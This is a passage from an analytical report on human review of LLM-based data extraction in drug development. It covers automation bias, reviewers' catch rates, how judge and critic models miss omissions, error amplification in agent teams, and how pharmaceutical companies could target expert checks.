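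Models trained on similar text and given the same prompt are likely to share mistakes. Here, they may have relied on the general rule that tDCS is non-invasive. The schema may also have contributed, because it required a single answer for a trial that combined invasive and non-invasive treatments. One row per treatment would have removed the ambiguity.

A majority of models can also be wrong. When asked whether each trial used brain stimulation, three models answered "unknown" for one trial, while Llama answered "yes" for all 67. The published accuracies imply that Llama was right, but this may not reflect careful reading, since Llama gave the same answer every time.

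Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects agreement for chance, makes the problem visible:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Llama agreed with each of the other three models on 66 of 67 trials. Kappa for those pairs is 0, because a model that always answers "yes" would agree that often by chance with any model that answers "yes" 66 times. The other three pairs agreed on every trial and have a kappa of 1. The average kappa across all six pairs is therefore 0.50, even though the average agreement is 99.3%.

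A second annotator checked the reference answers for 20 of the 67 trials and agreed with the expert on all of them. This agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct because both people co-wrote the study.

### Company archives without an answer key

Confidential study reports differ from these test documents in several ways, most of which make extraction harder. Many older reports are scans. TrialMind's tests used structured files from PubMed Central, a public archive of journal articles, and its developers note that documents requiring text recognition would need further engineering. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, an April 2026 evaluation of three models from 2024, included documents that needed text recognition but excluded scans whose quality was too low. A company cannot exclude a 1980s toxicology report because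 the scan is faint, and the company has no published error rate for such pages.

The models may also have been trained on the test papers. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, from 2024, acknowledges this possibility for the open-access articles it used. A model trained on a trial's results, or on a review that quotes them, could give the right number without extracting it correctly from the article. It would not have this advantage with a confidential report.

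Document length also affects the human checker. Most of the LEADS tasks used about 15 pages of text, whereas the 61 reports in Takeda's first application averaged more than 300 pages. Checking a quotation takes about as long in either case, but checking that nothing is missing takes far longer in the longer reports. But a full report often contains tables that a journal article leaves out, so there may be fewer numbers to calculate.

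A newer model may not make extraction much more accurate. *EviStreams*, published in September 2026, found that changing the model or the extraction method shifted F1 by only a few points across four collections of clinical studies, and not always in the same direction. Its designers concentrated on giving experts control over the extraction plan, field definitions and final decisions.

The hardest difference to overcome is that a drug company has no answer key. The LEADS team could use registry records, and the TrialMind team could use published reviews. A company has to make its own reference, which is difficult even for specialists. Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that a small group of experts could not guarantee a complete reference for hundreds of fields in protocols that sometimes exceed 100 pages. They used language models to help annotate the documents and choose between candidate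 answers. People then reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. This is practical, but if the models make the same mistake with high confidence, it can enter the reference, and the same error by the system being tested would then be scored as correct.

A reference made only by people also contains errors, which can make a good system look bad. If a pipeline fills 95 of 100 fields correctly and the reference is wrong on ten of those 95, the pipeline will appear to have only 85 right. The company should therefore have an expert check the report whenever the pipeline and the reference disagree, as Gartlehner's adjudicators did. It should also check some of the fields where they agree, because both may have made the same error.

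Double extraction can also give a rough estimate of how many findings both extractors missed. Suppose one toxicologist lists 90 findings from a set of scanned reports, another independently lists 80, and 72 findings are on both lists. The second toxicologist found 72 of the first one's 90, or 80%. If that rate holds for all findings, the second list's 80 findings are 80% of a total of about 100. Together the two lists contain 98 findings, so about two are missing from both.

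The estimate assumes that the two toxicologists miss findings for unrelated reasons. If both miss the same findings because a page is faint, the true number of missing findings will be higher than estimated. Replacing one toxicologist with a model would help only if the model could read that page. The estimate would be least reliable if both were replaced with models that use the same scanned text.

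## What happens when reviewers see the AI's answer first

Automation bias may help explain why more fabricated values survived in Gartlehner's live reviews when the checkers saw Claude's answer first. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who use software for advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

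Suppose a toxicologist is checking a summary of the invented rat study. Accepting the summary's NOAEL of 50 mg/kg when the report's tables show liver damage at that dose would be a commission error. If the summary leaves out a kidney finding, not looking for one would be an omission error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal documents drafted by AI, argues that reviewers can find such a gap only by redoing the work, though an empty kidney field in a schema could also reveal it.

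### Skin side effects in patients' notes

In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied patients taking immune checkpoint inhibitors. These cancer drugs make the immune system attack tumours, and they often cause skin reactions. Reviewers had to decide from more than two years of a patient's notes whether the treatment had caused such a reaction. This is difficult because a rash can have many causes and the relevant remarks may be spread over several visits.

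The pipeline searches the notes by meaning and by keyword, including common ways of writing that a patient has no rash. One agent combines the passages into a yes-or-no answer, and a critic agent checks it. The reviewer then sees the answer with the supporting excerpts and can accept or change it. Both agents ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has long been superseded.

Two pairs of reviewers assessed 160 patients, one pair by hand and the other with the pipeline. None of the four was a dermatologist, but a specialist had trained them. A dermatologist who treats the side effects of cancer drugs provided the correct answers.

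| Measure | By hand | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79% | 91% |
| Specificity | 87% | 92% |
| Precision | 76% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Time per patient, from a survey | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

The reviewers estimated that their time fell from 15 minutes to 10, which is a saving of a third, though the article describes it as about half. With only two people in each group, one careful reviewer could account for much of the difference in accuracy.

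Still, the assisted reviewers probably did more than accept the pipeline's recommendations. In a separate test on 100 patients, the pipeline alone had a recall of 82% and a specificity of 88%. If the 160 patients were about as difficult, reviewers who accepted every recommendation would have scored about the same, but these two did better.

The rise in agreement is weaker evidence, because both reviewers saw the same recommendations. Had they accepted all of them, they would have agreed on every patient, including those the pipeline got wrong. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often both were wrong. They imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction and that each assisted reviewer was wrong about 8.4% of patients on average. The two disagreed on 7.4%, and with a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of them must be wrong each time they disagree. The share of patients both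 got wrong is therefore

(2 × 8.4% − 7.4%) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.7%.

The same calculation gives about 4% for the pair working by hand. If the published scores are averages over the two reviewers, the pipeline mainly removed errors that comparing their answers would have exposed anyway, and the errors they shared did not become rarer.

Wrong recommendations may have caused some of the shared errors, but so could notes that would mislead anyone. Knowing how often reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation would help settle this, but Lu and colleagues do not report it.

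### What a critic agent can miss

Lu and colleagues also tested the pipeline with and without the critic, but the result is in a supplementary figure and the article gives no numbers. The critic checked whether the first agent's answer was internally consistent. An answer can be consistent and still wrong if the search missed the visit at which a doctor described the rash.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) suggests that this is a general weakness. It tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of AI-written notes about medical consultations. The judge had the transcript of each consultation and scored both a flawed note and a corrected copy. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the worse score in 79–94% of pairs if it contained added or altered content, but in only 50–63% if something was missing (guessing would give 50%).

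These judges ran with their reasoning turned off. Two more elaborate methods did better but still missed most of the notes with an omission. They flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of those notes, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports the same pattern in a November test of AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. A reviewer should therefore not take a critic's approval as a sign that an answer is complete.

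### Deliberately wrong advice

To measure how much wrong advice sways people, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

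| Outcome | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the errors did not affect those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

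All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The course clearly did not protect them completely. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. Other experiments compared wrong advice with no advice. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased advice also made clinicians less accurate, and a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

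Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly against wrong AI suggestions. The clearest figures come from an older experiment without an LLM, by Dratsch and colleagues, which is described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

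*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 experiment on written breast-imaging cases, also found less automation bias among more advanced trainees. Their odds of showing it were less than a tenth of those of less advanced trainees (odds ratio 0.09). The experiment included only about 20 residents, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

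### Better on average, worse when the AI is wrong

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study whose set-up resembles a document pipeline with citations. The system, CORA, which ran on Llama 4 Scout in the study, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. The 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

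Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct before seeing it | Physicians correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

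CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so the gains easily outweighed the losses. But when it was wrong, physicians would have done better without it. The average alone doesn't show this, and the more accurate the system, the less its errors affect the average.

The physicians rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and it had been right. Their decisions depended most on whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer. When CORA's answer contradicted their own correct one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's, but gave it up in 15 of 23 where one did.

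The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers seemed well supported, so the harder questions may have had more persuasive sources. The result still matters for drug archives, where wrong answers, such as DiscoVerse's monkey dose, can come with genuine sources.

### How far this applies to evidence review

The basic problem in the medical trials probably carries over to toxicology, but the percentages cannot be carried over because diagnosis and evidence review are different tasks. A physician has to infer a diagnosis that the case description does not state, whereas a toxicologist checking a NOAEL can usually find the correct value in the report. This should make a wrong answer easier to reject, but only if the toxicologist opens the report and finds the right table among hundreds of pages. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people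 defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify.

No published experiment seems to have given toxicologists, medical writers or drug-safety staff deliberately wrong advice from an LLM. The closest test of reviewing a draft is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them, and that four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

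*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and about as many omissions as false statements. People may therefore be more even than LLM judges in catching the two kinds of error, though four errors are too few to be sure. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports a more encouraging result, with human review reducing clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

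*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines the task most similar to checking a filled schema. It followed ten therapists who audited colleagues' notes on new patients against a 13-item checklist. From August 2025, the auditors saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4 for each item, with a short explanation.

On average, the share of items auditors passed rose by only about 2%. But the changes for individual auditors ranged from −35% to +35%, and the largest were on items where the auditors agreed with Claude more than 90% of the time. For instance, many more notes passed on trauma history, and many fewer on the treatment plan. Claude may have found remarks about trauma that auditors used to overlook, or the auditors may have stopped judging for themselves. Nobody had established the correct answers, so the study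 cannot show which explanation is right. Auditors saved 43 seconds per note, or 8%.

McLeod and colleagues point out that this kind of influence can also distort evaluations. If auditors lean towards Claude's answers and the company then judges Claude by their ratings, Claude will look more accurate than it is. The same could have happened at Roche, where experts scored DiscoVerse by comparing its finished answers with the sources. Having some of the experts find the answers before seeing DiscoVerse's would have shown whether this affected the scores.

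Pharmacists work closer to drug safety. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomized 30 pharmacists to two versions of an image-recognition system that checks whether a bottle contains the right pills. When the system's advice was wrong, the pharmacists looked longer at the pictures of the pills, which suggests they noticed a conflict. However, the bottle's contents and a reference picture were on the same screen as the advice. The researchers also set the system to be wrong in 21% of the trials, compared with about 1.5% normally, and people may check less carefully when they rarely see a mistake.

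*Trust but Verify* (2024) describes the opposite reaction at the FDA, where reviewers of side-effect reports were at first slow to accept AI tools, even though they had helped design them. They doubted that AI could judge whether a drug had caused a side effect. Three human adjudicators all agreed on that question for only 61% of reports. The reviewers were more open to a tool that finds duplicate reports, because a person can easily check whether two reports describe the same case.

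Reviewers may also defer to AI less in real workplaces than in simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report on the patient before the consultation. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of specialists without the report, so they probably did not copy much from it. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

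### Recording one's own judgement first

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Several studies suggest that the order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but were more susceptible when the AI's output came early.

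Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still abandon a correct one. All the physicians in the CORA study committed first, and correct answers were still given up. Seeing the AI's answer first also doesn't always do harm on balance. In a 2026 trial summarized in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

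In evidence review, LLMs can help reviewers find relevant studies they missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a literature review in which two people had both rejected a study directly on their topic. They changed their decision after two LLMs marked it as relevant.

The drawback is time, because forming an independent view of every field amounts to double extraction. A company could limit this step to a few important values. For example, the toxicologist could write down the NOAEL before opening the summary. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. From these, a company can count how often its reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, a figure that most of the studies of AI-assisted extraction did not report.

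### Showing the sources without a recommendation

If the recommendation itself misleads people, a pipeline could show only the passages it found and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Adding explanations to a recommendation did not remove the harm in Jabbour's study, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The CORA study suggests that sources can also increase that trust when they appear to support a wrong answer.

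Removing the recommendation would not help with omissions either, because the pipeline still chooses the excerpts. If it shows three excerpts about the liver and none about the kidneys, the reviewer may overlook the kidneys. Lu and colleagues could test this change with a third pair of reviewers who see the excerpts but not the yes-or-no answer.

### Planting known errors

Biro's study shows that planted errors can be used to measure how much a reviewer catches. A company could do the same in daily work by changing a dose or deleting a finding in some drafts, then restoring the correct text before anyone uses those drafts. These studies do not show whether planting errors also makes reviewers more careful.

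Measuring a reviewer's catch rate is slow if the planted errors are as rare as real ones. If one answer in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to check 1,000 answers to see 20 errors. A reviewer who catches six of them has a catch rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Pooling results from several reviewers would narrow the interval. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, and Litvak cautions that it is unknown how well the 100 errors in that test match those in real papers.

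Reviewers' behavior can offer simpler warning signs in the meantime. In O'Connell's November 2026 interview, *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the pharmaceutical consultant Brice Dreamer suggests watching for a correction rate that drops to zero or a sudden fall in review time. Dreamer acknowledges that either could mean the AI has improved or reviewers have stopped checking. Planted errors would help to distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer who is still checking will find some of them.

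### Limiting the workload

The case for limiting reviewers' workload rests mostly on theory. Tsai and colleagues list several possible reasons attention declines during long checking tasks, including fatigue, too much information and boredom. A tired reviewer needs fewer answers to check, but a bored one might benefit more from varied work. None of the experiments with AI advice varied the number of items per reviewer, so they offer no basis for a specific limit.

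When the pill-checking system also displayed how uncertain it was, pharmacists spent longer looking at the original pictures. The extra time may reflect useful caution or extra mental effort, and the eye-tracking data cannot show which. A company that adds confidence scores, explanations and critics' comments to every answer should measure whether its reviewers catch more errors with them, since reading them takes time.

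## Where an expert's time catches most errors

Reviewers have limited time, so a company has to decide which parts of a pipeline's work an expert should read. The four company systems use their experts at different points in the pipeline, and each point makes some errors easy to see and others almost impossible to see.

| System | Where the expert enters | What the expert sees | Errors this exposes | Errors this hides | What the company measured |
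|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoVerse (Roche) | Writing schemas; checking answers | A prose answer, a filled template and links to sources | Animal or planned doses reported as human ones | Studies the search missed | Accuracy of answers to seven questions |
| TSAssistant (Roche) | Correcting a draft by section | One section with its citations | Wrong or missing findings in that section | Copies of the same error in other sections | Agreement between runs, grounding, choice of animal proteins, effects of 12 revision requests |
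| PRINCE (Bayer) | Clarifying the question; choosing sources; editing prompts; checking citations and drafts | The question, the suggested sources and the prompt, then an answer with quotations | Ambiguous questions, overlooked data sources, missing instructions | Studies that a wrong label filtered out | User satisfaction; accuracy of study records |
| AutoIND (Takeda and Weave) | Adjusting prompts; reviewing the finished draft | A complete summary, with the study reports available | Wrong NOAELs, repetition, buried results | Missing study details, unless the reviewer returns to the reports | Drafting time; one writer's quality scores |

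None of the companies has published how many errors its experts catch in normal use, so the table can't show which company has placed its experts best. But in three of the four systems, the hidden errors are mainly omissions. PRINCE comes closest to addressing these omissions, because its users can add a data source before the search begins. According to Kulkarni, Bayer is also developing a way for users to choose the field of research before they ask, so that the choice no longer depends on a model detecting an ambiguity.

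### How good a final reviewer has to be

In *From Archives to Decisions*, Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) expect DiscoVerse to change the scientist's job from "search and synthesize" to "review and verify". We can use their results to work out how good the verification would have to be.

The published rates for the question about the effective dose in patients fit 175 answers: 50 correct positive answers, 20 false positives and 105 correct statements that no such dose was available. Suppose a reviewer reads the 70 positive answers, removes a share d of the false ones and leaves all the correct ones alone. Then

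precision = 50 ÷ (50 + 20 × (1 − d)).

| Share of false answers removed (d) | False answers left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 71% |
| 30% | 14 | 78% |
| 50% | 10 | 83% |
| 80% | 4 | 93% |
| 87% | 2.6 | 95% |

A reviewer of whole answers has to find 18 of the 20 errors to reach 95% precision, because finding 17 gives only 94.3%. The physicians in Biro's study caught about 30% of errors, and at that rate precision would reach only about 78%. Reviewers of DiscoVerse have shorter answers and links to the sources, so they may well do better, but Roche has not measured this.

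Real reviewers also sometimes remove correct doses. If this one removed five of the 50 correct doses, recall would drop from 100% to 90%, and the reviewer would have to catch slightly more of the wrong doses, 88%, to reach 95% precision. Removing a wrong dose is also quicker than finding the right one, but a scientist planning a study needs the right one.

For the treatment regimen, only 7 of the 76 positive answers were wrong, so a reviewer who caught four of them would bring precision above 95%. Ten positive answers contain about three errors on the effective dose but only about one on the regimen. If both take equally long to check, an expert will find about three times as many errors per hour on the effective dose.

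Error rates for each question are therefore an easy way to decide where to direct review, as long as the company keeps them up to date. These rates come from GPT-4.1, and a newer model might make fewer errors on the effective dose and more on something else. This reviewer also never checks the 105 negative answers, where any missed doses would be.

### Reviewing every stage or only the end

A company could also have experts check the work at each stage. Take a pipeline with five stages, each of which is right 97% of the time. Assume that errors at different stages are independent, that later stages never repair earlier errors, and that a single error spoils the final answer. Without any review, the share of correct answers is

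0.97⁵ ≈ 85.9%.

Now add a reviewer who catches and fixes 80% of the errors. Reviewing every stage cuts each stage's error rate from 3% to 0.6%, which gives

0.994⁵ ≈ 97.0%.

Reviewing only the final answer, with the same 80% catch rate, gives

1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.859) ≈ 97.2%.

One review seems to do slightly better than five, but only because the calculation assumes that a final reviewer who rejects an answer with more than one error fixes everything in it. About 0.8% of all answers have more than one error. If the reviewer had to find each error separately, the two approaches would tie at 97.0%. Either way, the four extra reviews gain nothing as long as errors are as visible at the end as they are earlier.

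Errors are often harder to catch in the final review than at an earlier step. For example, a mix-up with a sister compound is easier to notice in the search terms than in a finished draft with real citations. If the final reviewer catches only half of the wrong answers, the result falls to 92.9%.

Early review also saves time when errors take much longer to fix later. Suppose each stage review takes ten minutes, a final review takes 30, and correcting an error caught early takes another ten. Reviewing every stage then takes about 51 minutes per answer. A final review with an 80% catch rate finds something to fix in about 11% of answers, so reviewing only at the end takes less time unless each repair takes more than about three hours. Rerunning a search would rarely take that long, but correcting a long safety assessment might if a wrong finding in one section had already affected several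 others.

The calculation also assumes that all the stages are equally reliable. Reviewing just one of five equal stages would raise the share of correct answers only from 85.9% to 88.0%. But suppose the first stage is right 90% of the time and the other four 99%. The pipeline is about as reliable as before, at 86.5%, but reviewing only the first stage now raises that to 94.1%, compared with 93.2% for a final review that catches half of the errors. If interpreting the question is an agent's least reliable stage, spending a few seconds confirming the compound could catch more errors than spending half an hour reviewing the draft.

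A company needs an error rate for each stage to choose between these options. Bayer may have these figures, since Vieira-Vieira and colleagues tested PRINCE at intermediate stages as well as end to end, but they did not publish the scores.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a more general result for agents that work on separate subtasks. If nobody checks their outputs and one surviving error spoils the whole, the chance of failure is at most n times that of a single agent, where n is the number of agents. With a central checker that detects a share d of the errors, the same reasoning gives

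chance of failure ≤ n × (1 − d) × chance that one agent fails.

Under the assumptions above, the arithmetic also applies to consecutive stages. With five stages and an 80% catch rate, n × (1 − d) is 1, so the pipeline fails about as often as a single stage without review. Ten stages would need a 90% catch rate for the same result. Reviewers must therefore catch a larger share of errors whenever a stage is added to keep the failure rate the same, even if the new stage is as reliable as the others.

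### How far errors spread between agents

Zheng and colleagues argue in their TSAssistant paper that dividing work among agents stops errors from compounding only if something verifies the results. They cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on tasks including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded.

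The study's best-known figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator that checks their work. These factors estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than how many answers are wrong. The last column below, calculated from the published success rates, is closer to what a drug company would want to know.

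| Arrangement | Error amplification in the run records | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents whose outputs are joined unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus some debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

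Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues themselves put the amplification of task failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes the figures 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, which limits the factor to the number of agents. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so those figures cannot measure the same thing as the theorem's factor.

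The unchecked team did worst on both measures, which still supports the argument for verification. The breakdown by type of error is more useful for deciding what people should check. Under a coordinator, the rate of omitted context fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%, while numerical errors fell much less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. These tasks cannot establish whether document pipelines behave the same way, but if they do, a program or a person would need to check doses and safety margins separately, even after another agent has reviewed the text.

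Checking also used up resources. A coordinated team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and all arrangements had the same total reasoning budget. Coordination raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. It cut success from 56.8% to 28.2% on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before. Searching animal and clinical reports in parallel resembles the financial task. Working out a NOAEL from one study's tables is more like the planning task, so splitting it among agents could create errors that a reviewer would have to find.

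### Flags from models and programs

Suppose a pipeline extracts 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, and an expert has time to check only 200. A random selection would include about ten of the errors. Choosing the values with the highest warning scores might include 35 of the 50 if the scores are good. If the scores tend to be higher for correct values than for wrong ones, this selection would include fewer errors than a random one.

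The model's own uncertainty is an obvious candidate for such a score, because software can often calculate it from the model's token probabilities. One common measure is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each candidate token and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives "15" and "50" a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "50" a 97% chance and "15" the other 3%, the entropy is only 0.19 bits, even if the correct dose is 15.

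Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested this measure and two other automatic checks, or guardrails, on drug-safety reports, which describe harm that a patient may have suffered from a medicine or vaccine. The drug company GSK, which paid for the study, receives many of these reports in Japanese, and the team trained a model, mt5-xl, to turn them into English narratives for GSK's safety staff. The model was small and is long out of date. Experts found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127 of its 210 narratives, and judged only 73 clinically accurate.

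| Guardrail | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stray documents | Measures how much a document differs from known safety reports before the model processes it | Ranked a stray document as more unusual than a genuine report about 80% of the time |
| Mismatched names | Uses dictionaries to find drugs or side effects that appear in only one of the two texts | Flagged every invented drug name in a sample of 20 cases |
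| Uncertain words | Highlights the words with the highest entropy | More accurate narratives had higher average entropy |

The score separated stray documents from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test used 25 stray documents, 14 of which were Wikipedia articles. In a company archive, a stray document that matters is more likely to be a genuine toxicology report on a closely related compound, which this kind of score would probably have trouble detecting.

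Checking drug names worked best. If a drug appears in the English narrative or the Japanese report but not both, the program removes the case from normal processing for correction. It also accounts for drugs having both a brand name and a generic name. Hakim and colleagues treat an invented drug name as a "never event", an error so serious and preventable that the system should make it impossible.

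A sample of 20 cases is too small to establish that, however, because even 20 catches out of 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. The check also missed a misspelled drug name if the narrative spelled it correctly elsewhere, because the program matched the correct spelling and ignored the other. Matching names also cannot show whether the narrative gives each drug the right role. A narrative that identified the patient's blood-pressure tablet as the cause instead of the vaccine would pass if both texts named both products.

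Side effects were harder to match than drugs. Many went unmatched even in human translations, perhaps because side effects are often described in ordinary words. A reviewer asked to check every unmatched side effect would spend much of their time on false alarms. For an animal study, the same approach should work better for compound codes and dose levels than for descriptions of tissue changes.

Most surprisingly, the narratives with more errors had lower average entropy, meaning the model was less uncertain about them. The paper suggests that the model was overconfident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. A company that used this average to choose narratives for review would have sent its experts to the ones with fewer errors. Highlighting single words might still help within a narrative, but the paper gives only one example of this. Uncertainty may work better in newer models,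 and a company can test this by checking whether the flagged values in a sample are wrong more often than the others.

Hakim and colleagues also argue that programs should remove the worst errors before anyone reads the draft, because a reviewer who corrects an invented fact may later remember it as true. They did not test this. Running the programs first still makes sense because an expert shouldn't spend time on errors that a dictionary lookup can find.

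### Disagreement, consequences and random samples

Disagreement between runs or models can also help an expert decide what to check first. For TSAssistant, Zheng and colleagues suggest more targeted human review of the categories that varied most between runs, such as hormonal disruption. An expert with an hour for a report could start with those and leave liver toxicity until later. Checking only the disagreements can save a lot of reading, since the two extractions in Gartlehner's live reviews differed on fewer than a quarter of the items. However, it misses any error that all the models share.

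Uncertainty and disagreement both estimate how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do. To include both, a company could rank each value by

benefit of review per minute = chance of error × catch rate × cost of the error ÷ minutes to check.

Suppose a NOAEL has a 3% chance of being wrong, and an expert who spends six minutes checking it would catch an error 80% of the time. The recorded rat strain has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a one-minute check would catch an error 90% of the time. If a wrong NOAEL does 100 times as much harm as a wrong strain, and we count the harm from a wrong strain as 1, checking the NOAEL prevents an average of 0.40 units of harm per minute and checking the strain prevents 0.09. The expert should check the NOAEL first, although it is less likely to be wrong and takes longer to check.

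The harm an error does is hard to estimate because it depends on how people will use the answer. A wrong strain hardly matters to someone looking up an old study, but matters a great deal to someone choosing past control animals to replace new ones. Scientists could set a separate value for the harm in each use when they write a schema.

A ranking like this can also mislead if the estimated chance of error leaves out certain kinds of mistake. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of AI answers about drug-induced liver injury, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. For example, a pipeline might cite a real report of raised liver enzymes in rats as proof that a compound damages the human liver. A citation check would find the record and rate the answer as low-risk.

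Random samples guard against such blind spots because they include answers that every other method would skip. *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, which proposes ways for health services to monitor these models, lists the share of factual errors that an expert finds in sampled outputs as one measure of accuracy. The sample must be fairly large to give much reassurance. If an expert checks 50 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error.

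For DiscoVerse, the most valuable sample would be of its "not available" answers. An expert could take 30 of them and search the archive without starting from the passages the pipeline retrieved. This would be slow, but it would test the system's near-perfect recall, which is the strength most open to doubt.

### Fewer checks as models improve

As models get better, reviewers take longer to find each error. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer and catches 80% of errors needs 25 minutes on average to find one error if one answer in ten is wrong, and more than four hours if one in 100 is wrong.

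Review can even start to do harm. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct answers. Once the pipeline's error rate falls below about 1.2%, the reviewer introduces more errors than they remove:

0.8 × 1.2% ≈ 1% × 98.8%.

Both the 80% and the 1% are invented, but any reviewer who sometimes spoils a correct answer has such a break-even point.

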